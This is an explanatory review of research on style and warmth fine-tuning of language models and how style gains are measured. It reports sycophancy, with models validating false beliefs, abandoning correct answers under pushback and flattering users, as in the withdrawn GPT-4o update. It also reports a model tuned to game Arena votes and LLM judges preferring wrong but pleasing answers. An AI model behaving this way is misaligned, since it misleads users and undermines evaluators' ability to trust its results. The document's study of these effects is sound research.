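Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm raised their error rate by about 7 points, while training them to be cold barely changed it for two of the three models. If a cold style has no effect of its own, then training itself adds almost no errors and warmth accounts for the whole increase. But if a cold style prevents 3 points of errors by making answers more direct, then training itself adds 3 points and warmth adds only about 4. The cold control shows that tone matters, but not how much a warm model differs from one trained on a neutral tone.

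The no-tone control measures $t$ directly. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, $t$ was 6.3 points and $t + w$ was 5.9, so $w$ was −0.4. This control also has a weakness, because a model rewrote the warm answers but not the no-tone ones. If rewriting made the old ChatGPT answers clearer or more correct, it could hide a loss of accuracy caused by warmth. The cold control doesn't have this problem, because the same model rewrote both the warm and the cold answers.

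The value of $t$ also depends on how heavily one trains the model. Two passes over 1,617 conversations in batches of 16 come to about 200 updates. Shi and colleagues made about 500 updates, with batches twice as large, a learning rate twice as high and a LoRA rank of 16 instead of 8. Heavier training probably causes more forgetting, whatever the tone. Their models were also small, and the only model in both studies, Llama 3.1 8B, was the one that lost general knowledge in the warmth study. The no-tone result may not hold for a 70-billion-parameter model trained lightly.

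The studies also scored answers differently. The warmth study scored free-text answers, as a user would see them. Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, and for TriviaQA they required an exact match with the expected answer after minor clean-up. Such tests can lower a model's score because its answer format changed, and they can miss cases where a model answers correctly on the test but gives a user a more comforting answer instead. Before training, Llama scored only 39% on GSM8K, compared with about 84% in Li and colleagues' tests of the same model, so the prompt or the required format was already lowering its score.

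The largest effects in the warmth study appeared when users stated false beliefs or sounded sad, and Shi and colleagues did not test their no-tone models under those conditions. They did measure sycophancy, by having a model read about a user who holds an opinion and then choose between that opinion and others. But the untrained Llama already chose the user's opinion 96% of the time, so the measure could show only a small increase.

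Their own prompting experiment is evidence that warmth alone can lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B scored 74% on TruthfulQA with a system prompt asking for direct, concise answers, but 58% with Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth instructions. On a set of medical reasoning questions, its score fell from 43% to 22%. Its GSM8K score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer warmth prompt led it to write out more of its working. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, lost only about one point on TruthfulQA.

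The studies support a narrower claim than either title suggests. Training on borrowed chat data can make small models less accurate whatever the tone, so part of the accuracy loss attributed to warmth may come from fine-tuning itself. The cold control and the prompting tests make it unlikely that fine-tuning explains the whole loss, particularly in larger models. An experiment could settle the question by training large models on the original answers with Ibrahim and colleagues' settings, then testing them on the same free-text questions with sad and mistaken users.

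### Matching the tone to the task

Shi and colleagues next tried a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples, mostly from the training splits of datasets close to their benchmarks, including GSM8K and MedQA. GPT-4o wrote two answers to every prompt, one that was always warm and one in a tone chosen to suit the prompt: direct for mathematics, logic and law, firm for users who were wrong, professional for medicine and safety, and warm for emotional support.

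This lowered accuracy far less. Scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA fell by an average of 0.6 points with uniformly warm answers and 1.9 with varied tones, so the varied tones don't explain why the losses were small. More likely reasons are the more relevant questions, the better answers and the smaller amount of training, but the experiment changed all three at once.

Varied tones led to higher honesty scores than uniformly warm ones. Warm answers lowered the MASK honesty score by 9 to 23 points, while varied tones raised it by 20 points on Qwen3 and lowered it by 6 to 8 on the other two models. With varied tones, Llama also became less sycophantic, choosing an answer other than the user's 9.6% of the time instead of 3.7%. Llama's score on HumanEval, the programming test, fell by 11 points with varied tones but rose by 7 with warm ones. The dataset contained no programming source, so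 it's hard to say why.

A prompt achieved something similar without training by instructing the model to put accuracy first and tone second, and never to soften a correct answer or agree with a wrong claim. Compared with the direct, concise prompt, it raised Llama's TruthfulQA score from 74% to 80% and its empathy rating on counselling questions from 3.5 to 3.8 out of 5. The stronger warmth instructions raised empathy to 4.7, so the accuracy-first prompt missed most of the possible gain in warmth.

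### Factual questions from emotional users

Shi and colleagues built EMOFACT to test emotion and accuracy together. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their benchmarks and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence from the user before or after each one. This gave 13,312 emotional versions without changing the original questions or their correct answers. They tested Llama and DeepSeek-R1 before training and after each of the two kinds of training on the smaller dataset.

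Emotion raised some scores and lowered others. Honesty on MASK improved in all six cases, by 5 to 24 points. Accuracy on medical reasoning fell in five of the six, with the largest drop in the untrained Llama, from 43% to 29%. That model sometimes directed the user to a crisis service instead of answering the medical question. TriviaQA scores stayed the same or fell by up to 5 points.

The warmth study found that sadness widened the accuracy gap between warm and original models. EMOFACT shows no such pattern on the factual tests (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA). Emotional sentences lowered the warm Llama's scores by 2 points on average and didn't change the untrained Llama's average. For DeepSeek-R1, the average change was the same for the warm and untrained versions. But these warm models had trained on questions much like the test questions, and none of EMOFACT's emotional sentences suggests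 a wrong answer. The results therefore don't contradict the warmth study's finding about sad users with false beliefs.

### Reinforcement learning for empathy

Shi and colleagues also trained Qwen 2.5 7B by reinforcement learning, with a reward based mainly on empathy. The model wrote eight replies to each of 3,000 prompts from emotional conversations. A judge model scored how well each reply understood the user, how warmly it was written and whether it met an unspoken need. Smaller terms in the reward discouraged long replies and favored clarity and accuracy, which the judge rated without a correct answer to compare against.

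The empathy rating rose from 3.6 to 3.9 out of 5. Factual recall on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29%, and honesty on MASK fell from 26% to 20%. TruthfulQA and GSM8K stayed level, and MedQA rose by 2 points. MASK has only 125 questions, so its six-point drop represents seven or eight questions.

This is a single run on one model. It also lacks the control that Shi and colleagues had asked for in the warmth study, which here would mean repeating the training with a reward unrelated to empathy. Without it, the losses could come from reinforcement learning on emotional conversations in general.

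### Warm answers to disagreeable users

If warmth and agreement tend to appear together in the training data, a developer could try to separate them with examples in which the assistant is kind to a difficult user. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, did this with about 3,000 exchanges from the same ChatGPT collection. GPT-4o rewrote the user's messages to sound low in the personality trait of agreeableness, which made them sceptical and blunt, and rewrote the replies to be warm and calming without endorsing harmful premises.

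One study trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on paired rewriting and compared them with versions trained on ordinary warm rewriting. It measured safety, not factual accuracy. Ordinary warm rewriting made two of the four models more likely to comply with harmful requests than before training, while paired rewriting made all four less likely to comply.

Rewriting only the user's messages improved safety but made the models little or no warmer. Adding the warm replies made all four warmer than the original models, although Llama and Mistral gained only about half as much warmth as they did from ordinary warm training.

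The safety result is less certain than it appears. On direct harmful requests, the advantage over ordinary warm training was statistically significant only for Llama after correction for multiple comparisons. Llama had complied with 94% of these requests before any training. The scoring program searched for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as harmful. In one published example of a warm refusal, the model responds that it isn't sure what the user means by torture and offers to help once it has more detail.

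MMLU scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. The study didn't test whether the models still corrected false beliefs. It therefore suggests a way to write better warm training data to address the problem Ibrahim and colleagues found, but doesn't show that it works.

### From imitation to preference pairs

These training experiments used SFT or reinforcement learning, while many style projects use DPO. In SFT, the model also learns to imitate any validation or hedging that rewriting added to the warm answers. DPO trains the model on the contrast between two answers, so it should do less harm if both are equally accurate and correct the user to the same extent.

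Even then, some risk remains if the starting model is already less accurate when it answers warmly. The prompting tests suggest this is true of some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Maiya and colleagues' "loving" persona also lowered Qwen's TruthfulQA score, though not Gemma's.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

Preferences collected from people carry a further risk because raters may favour agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer an answer when it matched the user's views. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's replies about 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic model's.

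A model should agree with a user who is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, recorded whether each user's claim was valid before judging the answers. They examined three sets of human preferences: HH-RLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues; Chatbot Arena, which has votes by visitors to a public website; and Community Alignment, which has choices by annotators in five countries. An LLM judge scored each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The first three columns give the share of comparisons. The last three give the share in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

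| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and note that much of it appears where agreement is appropriate. The last column shows a large difference between data sources. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or a relationship, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide margin, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

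Even a weak preference can have a strong effect on training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF. If the answers differed only in agreeableness, the ideal DPO solution with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer over the other by about 35. For Community Alignment, the factor would be about 2.7. Real training usually stops well short of the ideal solution, and the answers also differ in many other ways.

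LLM judges may favour sycophantic answers more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that LLM judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The judge's instructions also affect how sycophantic the trained model becomes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against scoring guides that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing the values produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement. Values picked at random increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, so the risk comes from some instructions and not from automated judging in general.

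### Which stage of training adds sycophancy?

Preference training isn't always the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared checkpoints from three open model families and found that SFT usually brought the largest rise in sycophancy. DPO added 7.2 points for Tülu 3 and 2.2 for Olmo 3 on a test of how often a model switches to a wrong answer when challenged. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) found that most of the model families it examined already deferred to users and gave in to objections before post-training.

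Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. A wrong answer in the question influenced all the pretrained models they tested. It was uncommon before post-training for models to abandon a correct answer after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", but this behaviour appeared with SFT. DPO then made it less common in Tülu 3 and more common in Olmo 2.

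Different tests of the same model can therefore give different pictures of DPO's effect. For Olmo 3, Blank and colleagues found that the rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage, whereas the other test showed a rise of only 2.2 points. They also trained 15 models with DPO on answers from different pairs of models. The more sycophantic the source of the chosen answers was relative to the source of the rejected ones, the more sycophantic the trained model became. A developer who takes warm answers from one model and plain answers from another may therefore change the trained model's sycophancy as well as its tone.

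### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-known case in a commercial product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update was meant to make the default personality feel "more intuitive and effective". Instead, the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

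According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, combined to cause the problem. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

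The update also changed how the model used its memory of users, and OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a related effect in 14 models. Adding a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

Most of the tests before release had looked good. OpenAI's standard evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. However, no test required for release measured sycophancy. Expert testers who tried the model by hand did not explicitly flag it either, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Some testers did say the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong. It said it would add sycophancy tests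 to its release process and would block a launch over personality or behaviour problems, even when user trials looked good.

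## How can a gain in style be measured?

A developer can measure a gain in style by comparing the trained model's answers with the original's, using human raters, an LLM judge or an automatic score. The usual result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. People use win rates to support three separate claims: that the model acquired the target style, that users prefer it, and that the answers are better. Win rates can easily overstate the gain because both people and LLM judges tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that has only become wordier will often win more.

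### Blind votes by people

In a blind vote, a person sees two unlabelled answers to the same prompt and picks one. This is the most direct measure of preference, but what the result means depends on the question voters answer. Çalık and Akkus asked which answer was more human-like, so their vote measures style rather than preference.

The best-known blind vote is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and choose the better answer. On November 22, 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

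Voters can see an answer's length and layout at a glance but often can't check its facts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes blind comparisons that appeared during users' ordinary chats. An answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Some of the longer answers were presumably more useful, so bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that voters associated the wait with deeper thought, but admits that some unmeasured difference between the models could explain the preference.

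Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more biases in votes cast during ongoing chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the organization whose model had written the earlier turns. Showing the answers in random order prevents the first bias from helping either model. The second may mean that people like a conversation to continue in a familiar voice, which would put a newly trained style at a disadvantage. Arena did not test that explanation.

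### LLM judges

Using an LLM judge instead of human voters makes it cheap to run thousands of comparisons. AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

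A model's win rate can change a lot without any training. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible while still including all the necessary information. Against the model's own standard answers, the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3% and the concise ones 22.9%.

A model's win rate also depends on the judge. Mistral Large had a win rate of 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus and 45.5% with itself. Self-preference probably explains only part of the last figure, because Mistral Large also gave three other models win rates 4 to 10 points higher than GPT-4 Turbo did. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order. Even so, a developer whose chosen answers came from one model should use a different model as the judge.

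### Classifiers of tone

A trained classifier predicts a label, such as "warm" or "sarcastic", for a single answer. Researchers can use these labels to show that a style has become more common without asking people which answers they prefer.

Classifiers fail when they rely on cues that merely accompanied the label in their training data. If most of the warm examples contained emojis, a classifier might rate "Your flight is cancelled 😊" as warmer than a considerate reply without one. Training a model to raise this score would teach it to use emojis. Testing the classifier on warm answers without emojis and cold answers with them would reveal the problem.

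A correct label also doesn't show that the tone suits the occasion. Wu and colleagues point out that reassurance may be appropriate when someone discloses something personal, and that a bad habit can't be identified from frequency alone. They recommend comparing a model's phrases with human writing for a similar purpose and audience. They also recommend separate measures of repetition, suitability and effects on the user's beliefs.

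### Likelihood-based warmth scores

A likelihood-based score needs no labelled examples. It uses a small language model to calculate how probable an answer $y$ is after two different introductions, for example "My friend said" and "A stranger said":

$$S(y) = \log \frac{P(y \mid \text{“My friend said”})}{P(y \mid \text{“A stranger said”})}$$

A positive score means the small model rates the words as more typical of a friend than of a stranger. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's measure of human-like tone works the same way.

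The score reflects associations in the small model's training text, which may differ from what readers feel. An invented story about a grandmother could score highly because friends tell such stories. Length can also inflate the score. If every token is about 1% more probable after the friendly introduction, a 100-token answer scores about 1 and a 200-token answer about 2, although the tone is the same. Dividing by the number of tokens removes this effect.

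Neither classifiers nor likelihood scores measure factual accuracy, so a warm answer can score equally well whether it is right or wrong.

### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval by estimating what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They first fitted a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from several added terms, to the judge's preferences:

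$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $\theta$ is the strength of each. The difference in length between their answers is $\Delta\ell$, and its standard deviation is $\mathrm{sd}(\Delta\ell)$. The fitted coefficient $\phi$ describes how strongly length affects the judge's choice. Because tanh levels off, each further increase in the length difference has less effect. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which affects the two models by different amounts, $\psi$.

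They then set the difference in length to zero, which removes the middle term, and averaged over all the instructions:

$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)\big]$$

The result is still a win rate, and a model compared with itself still gets 50%. Each cell in the table gives the original win rate, then the length-controlled one, both in percent.

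| Model | Told to be concise | No added instruction | Told to be detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

The correction removes most of the advantage of detailed answers but leaves some of the penalty for concise ones, perhaps because very short answers omit useful material. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though this improvement may be due to chance (p = 0.07).

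Length-controlled win rates can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except good ones about as long as the baseline's. The original win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9% by counting the losses as an effect of short length. The published method penalizes large values of $\phi$, which reduced the estimate to 12.2%. That is still well above the original win rate, so a corrected score can't replace reading some of the answers.

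### Higher chat scores without better models

Length control became necessary partly because preference training had started to raise automatic chat scores faster than it improved anything else. In spring 2024, Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* called this the "chattiness paradox". Methods such as DPO made models more useful and pleasant, but many developers overused them, and their models' AlpacaEval scores rose without a proportional rise on Chatbot Arena, which was harder to game.

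In Dubois and colleagues' results, Snorkel AI's fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, keeping the best of 16 attempts, had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 29.0%. Its answers were almost twice as long as Claude's. With length control, its win rate fell to 30.0% and Claude's rose to 40.4%.

Some gains from preference training persist on a harder test. Interconnects also describes Starling Beta, an open model that rose ten places on Chatbot Arena through preference training. Its answers became longer too, but apparently in a way that helped the voters.

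### Style control in arena rankings

Chatbot Arena needed a correction of its own. The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength for each language model in place of a reward for each answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the site, added style features to this formula as covariates, meaning other variables that help predict the vote:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big)$$

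The strengths of the two models are $s_A$ and $s_B$. Each $z_k$ describes a difference in style between their answers, and its weight $w_k$ is how much that difference affects votes. One feature is length, and the others count headings, bold passages and lists in Markdown, a simple code for formatting text. The logistic regression estimates strengths and weights together from all the votes, and the leaderboard ranks the models by strength alone.

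For length, the feature starts from the relative difference:

$$z_{\text{length}} = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}\right)$$

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as almost equal in length, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. Normalizing puts the features on a common scale, so their weights are comparable. The table gives the weights from regressions with both kinds of feature and with only one.

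| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. Adding length to the regression cuts the weight on lists by almost three quarters, because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok 2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI uses a similar correction that also controls for loading time. In its rankings, controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th.

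### A 60% win rate after correction

Suppose a style-trained model wins 60% of blind votes against its starting version. The log-odds of winning, the scale on which the terms of a logistic regression add up, are

$$\log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 0.405$$

The trained model's answers have 250 tokens and the original's have 150, so the relative difference is 100/400, or 0.25. Suppose this is one standard deviation in the voting data, so that $z_{\text{length}} = 1$, and the formatting is the same. With LMSYS's weight, length contributes 0.249 to the log-odds. Without it, the win rate is

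$$\sigma(0.405 - 0.249) = \sigma(0.156) \approx 0.54$$

The lead over 50% shrinks from 10 points to 4. With 500 votes, the sampling error is about 2 points, so the corrected lead could easily be due to chance. If the trained model's answers had 450 tokens, the relative difference would be 0.5, or two standard deviations, and the corrected win rate would be about 48%, so the longer answers would account for the entire win.

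The weight for length was estimated from other people's votes on other models, so a developer should estimate it again from the votes they collect, if possible. That requires some prompts on which the two models' answers are about equally long. If one model's answers are always longer by the same proportion, the regression cannot separate voters' preference for that model from their preference for longer answers.

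These corrections can also hide part of a real improvement. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that explains its reasoning step by step, which may make it both longer and more accurate. Extra length may also be part of the style being trained. It is therefore best to report both the original and corrected win rates.

Corrections for style can also remove too little, because counts of tokens and headings do not measure friendliness. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes sentiment control, which also adjusts for the number of emojis and for five categories of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. This correction is also observational, and LMArena notes that a positive tone may accompany better answers.

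### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. The launch announcement, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second, but several testers found that Maverick performed quite differently elsewhere.

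LMArena, as the site was then called, responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with many emoticons. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth place, still far above the standard version. The experimental version may have had other qualities that voters liked, such as its tone, or it may have given better answers, and the votes can't distinguish between these explanations. The Decoder also warns that the differences in score between models were often small, so the gap of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality. By November 2026, the standard version had fallen to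 260th as newer models joined the leaderboard.

Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (updated on April 30, 2026), do not forbid tuning a model to please voters, but they require that the public be able to use any model on the leaderboard. A developer that submits a model before release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. The developer may choose the system prompt, which can itself change the model's style.

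Developers may also test several variants privately before choosing one to release. The highest-scoring variant is likely to have benefited partly from luck, so its score tends to be too high. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until the model has collected enough votes after release.

Arena controls for style in its ranking formula by extending the Bradley–Terry model, according to its *FAQ*. In August 2025, Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula, without style control, because style seemed to affect votes on search answers differently.

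### When style outweighs correctness

None of these corrections shows whether the preferred answers are right. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had models write deliberately flawed answers, which crowd workers, experts and LLM judges then compared. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) cites a similar finding by Feuer and colleagues that LLM judges often put a pleasing style ahead of factual substance.

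The GSM8K experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. The gap between the two copies' scores means that only the copy trained on mathematics was right on at least 31.8% of the problems. GPT-4o preferred that copy's answer on 0.24% of the problems and the chat copy's on 84.4%, which leaves about 15.4% as ties. Even if all the ties were on problems that only the mathematics copy got right, GPT-4o must have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on at least 16% of the problems.

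Human votes on everyday prompts can also miss differences in ability. Scale AI compared versions of Claude with and without extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Extended thinking helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to affect the ranking much. After style control, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1,094 without extended thinking and 1,067 with it.

### Separate tests for separate claims

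A developer can use a classifier, a likelihood score or a vote on which answer is warmer to show that a model has acquired the target style. The test prompts should include kinds that were absent from the training data, and some that call for a plain answer, such as a request for a bare number, to check that the model can drop the style.

To show that users prefer the style, the developer needs the intended users to vote blind for the answer they would rather receive. The answers should be about equally long, or the analysis should control for length and formatting. An LLM judge can help compare many versions during development if its choices agree with a sample of these users' votes.

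To show that the answers are better, the developer needs questions with known answers, including capability tests, or experts who can check the facts. The developer also needs to test the judge, for example by writing four answers to each question: warm and correct, warm and wrong, plain and correct, and plain and wrong. Suppose a judge prefers the warm answer 70% of the time when both are correct, and the plain, correct answer 55% of the time when the alternative is warm and wrong. Warmth then adds 0.85 to the log-odds that the judge prefers an answer, and correctness adds 0.20 more than that, or 1.05. If the two effects are additive, the judge will choose the wrong answer 26% of the time when both answers have the same tone, compared with 45% when only the wrong answer is warm.

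Preference also needs testing over many turns, because a cheerful opening may win a single vote but become tiresome by the twentieth reply. Wu and colleagues note that a verbal tic can only be identified by observing it repeatedly, either across similar conversations or within a long one. Scale AI's comparisons take place within conversations, but each vote concerns one pair of replies. A better test would have each user hold several complete conversations with one model, on different days, and give a rating at the end. In some conversations, the user could make a false claim or object to a correct answer, to test whether the model stays accurate as well as friendly.

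Even a lasting preference would not show that the answers are good for the user. Wu and colleagues summarize three experiments with 2,405 participants, which Cheng and others published in *Science* in 2026. Advice that validated the participants made them more certain they were right and less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict. They still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

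## How can one check that general capabilities were preserved?

The basic check is to give the original and style-trained models the same questions, with the same prompts and scoring, then compare their results question by question and show that any loss is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. The questions should test more than knowledge. A third model, trained on the same prompts as the style-trained model but without the new style, helps to identify the cause of any loss. Much of the recent research on such comparisons is about compressed models, which store their weights less precisely so that they run faster. The same statistical methods apply to style training, which also produces a model very similar to the original.

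### What to test

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's abilities and behaviour into three groups and tests them with about 19,300 samples based on 28 existing benchmarks.

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, mathematics, code, use of a supplied text, rephrased questions, other languages |
| WILL | What it does by default | Refusals, reactions to incomplete requests, coverage, length, formatting |
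| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Format rules, use of tools, keeping to earlier instructions, long documents, citations |

Some of the tests are modified benchmarks. For example, Thede and colleagues cut the final question off a long prompt to see how a model handles an incomplete request.

In one study, researchers trained seven instruct models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and reported each change in score as a percentage of the original model's score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. When DPO and instruction tuning, a form of SFT, used the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size, scores fell by about 2.5% on average after DPO and 12.7% after instruction tuning. DPO still clearly changed the target behaviour. In the medical runs, an LLM judge preferred the DPO-trained models' advice to the original models' in 69–89%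 of comparisons.

These averages hide larger changes. DPO on legal data lowered some multilingual scores by about 9%, and Llama became less likely to refuse unsafe requests. In another case, Qwen 3 Next 80B scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval after training on legal data, but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%. A developer who ran only MMLU-Pro and IFEval would have seen a slight improvement. Casual pairs written entirely in English could plausibly cause the same kind of loss, though its size may differ because legal data are not style data.

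Thede and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a loss as a percentage of the score makes weak models look less stable, because the same loss in points is a larger percentage of a low score. It helps to report the loss in points as well.

When a model is trained to be chattier, some changes in the WILL group are intended. The developer should list these before testing, for example more contractions and fewer bullet points, and treat any other change as a possible loss. A reasonable minimum is one demanding test each of knowledge, mathematics, code, instruction following, other languages and long conversations, plus a sample of the tasks users bring to the product.

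### Calibration and diversity

A model can keep its accuracy but become overconfident. It is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\big|$$

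Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly before and after training, but its average confidence rises from 75% to 92%. An accuracy test would show no change, but the calibration error would now be at least 17 points. Style pairs could cause this if the casual answers say "definitely" where the formal ones say "probably". There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, so developers need to measure it themselves.

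A model's confidence in an answer can be measured from its token probabilities or from a number it gives when asked. The second kind is harder to collect. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) excluded an average of 17% of responses because a program could not find the answer or the confidence in the text. If the model trained for conversational style loses more responses this way than the original model, the two calibration scores cover different questions. Evaluators should therefore compare the models only on questions where both gave a usable response, and report how many questions they left out.

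Training can also make a model's answers more alike. To measure this in summaries, Karouzos and colleagues generate 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. They count distinct word sequences, measure how similar the answers are in meaning, and check how often sentences from different answers contradict or imply one another. A model that opened every reply with the same joke would vary less in wording but not necessarily in ideas, and comparing the measures would help show which kind of variety was lost. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, SFT made the lengths of a model's answers more uniform, which is one sign of lower diversity.

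### A control trained on the same prompts

A drop in benchmark scores may come from the extra training rather than the new style. To find out which, the developer can train a control model on the same prompts, with the same settings and number of updates, but without the change in style.

In SFT, the control model can train on the original answers, like the no-tone version in Shi and colleagues' study of warmth. Qwen3 8B's HumanEval score fell from 76% to 63% both after training on warm answers and after training on the same conversations in their original tone, which suggests that the warmth did not cause the drop. The control did not acquire the warm style. Llama's empathy rating on counselling questions rose from 3.47 to 4.28 out of 5 with the warm data and fell to 3.25 with the original answers.

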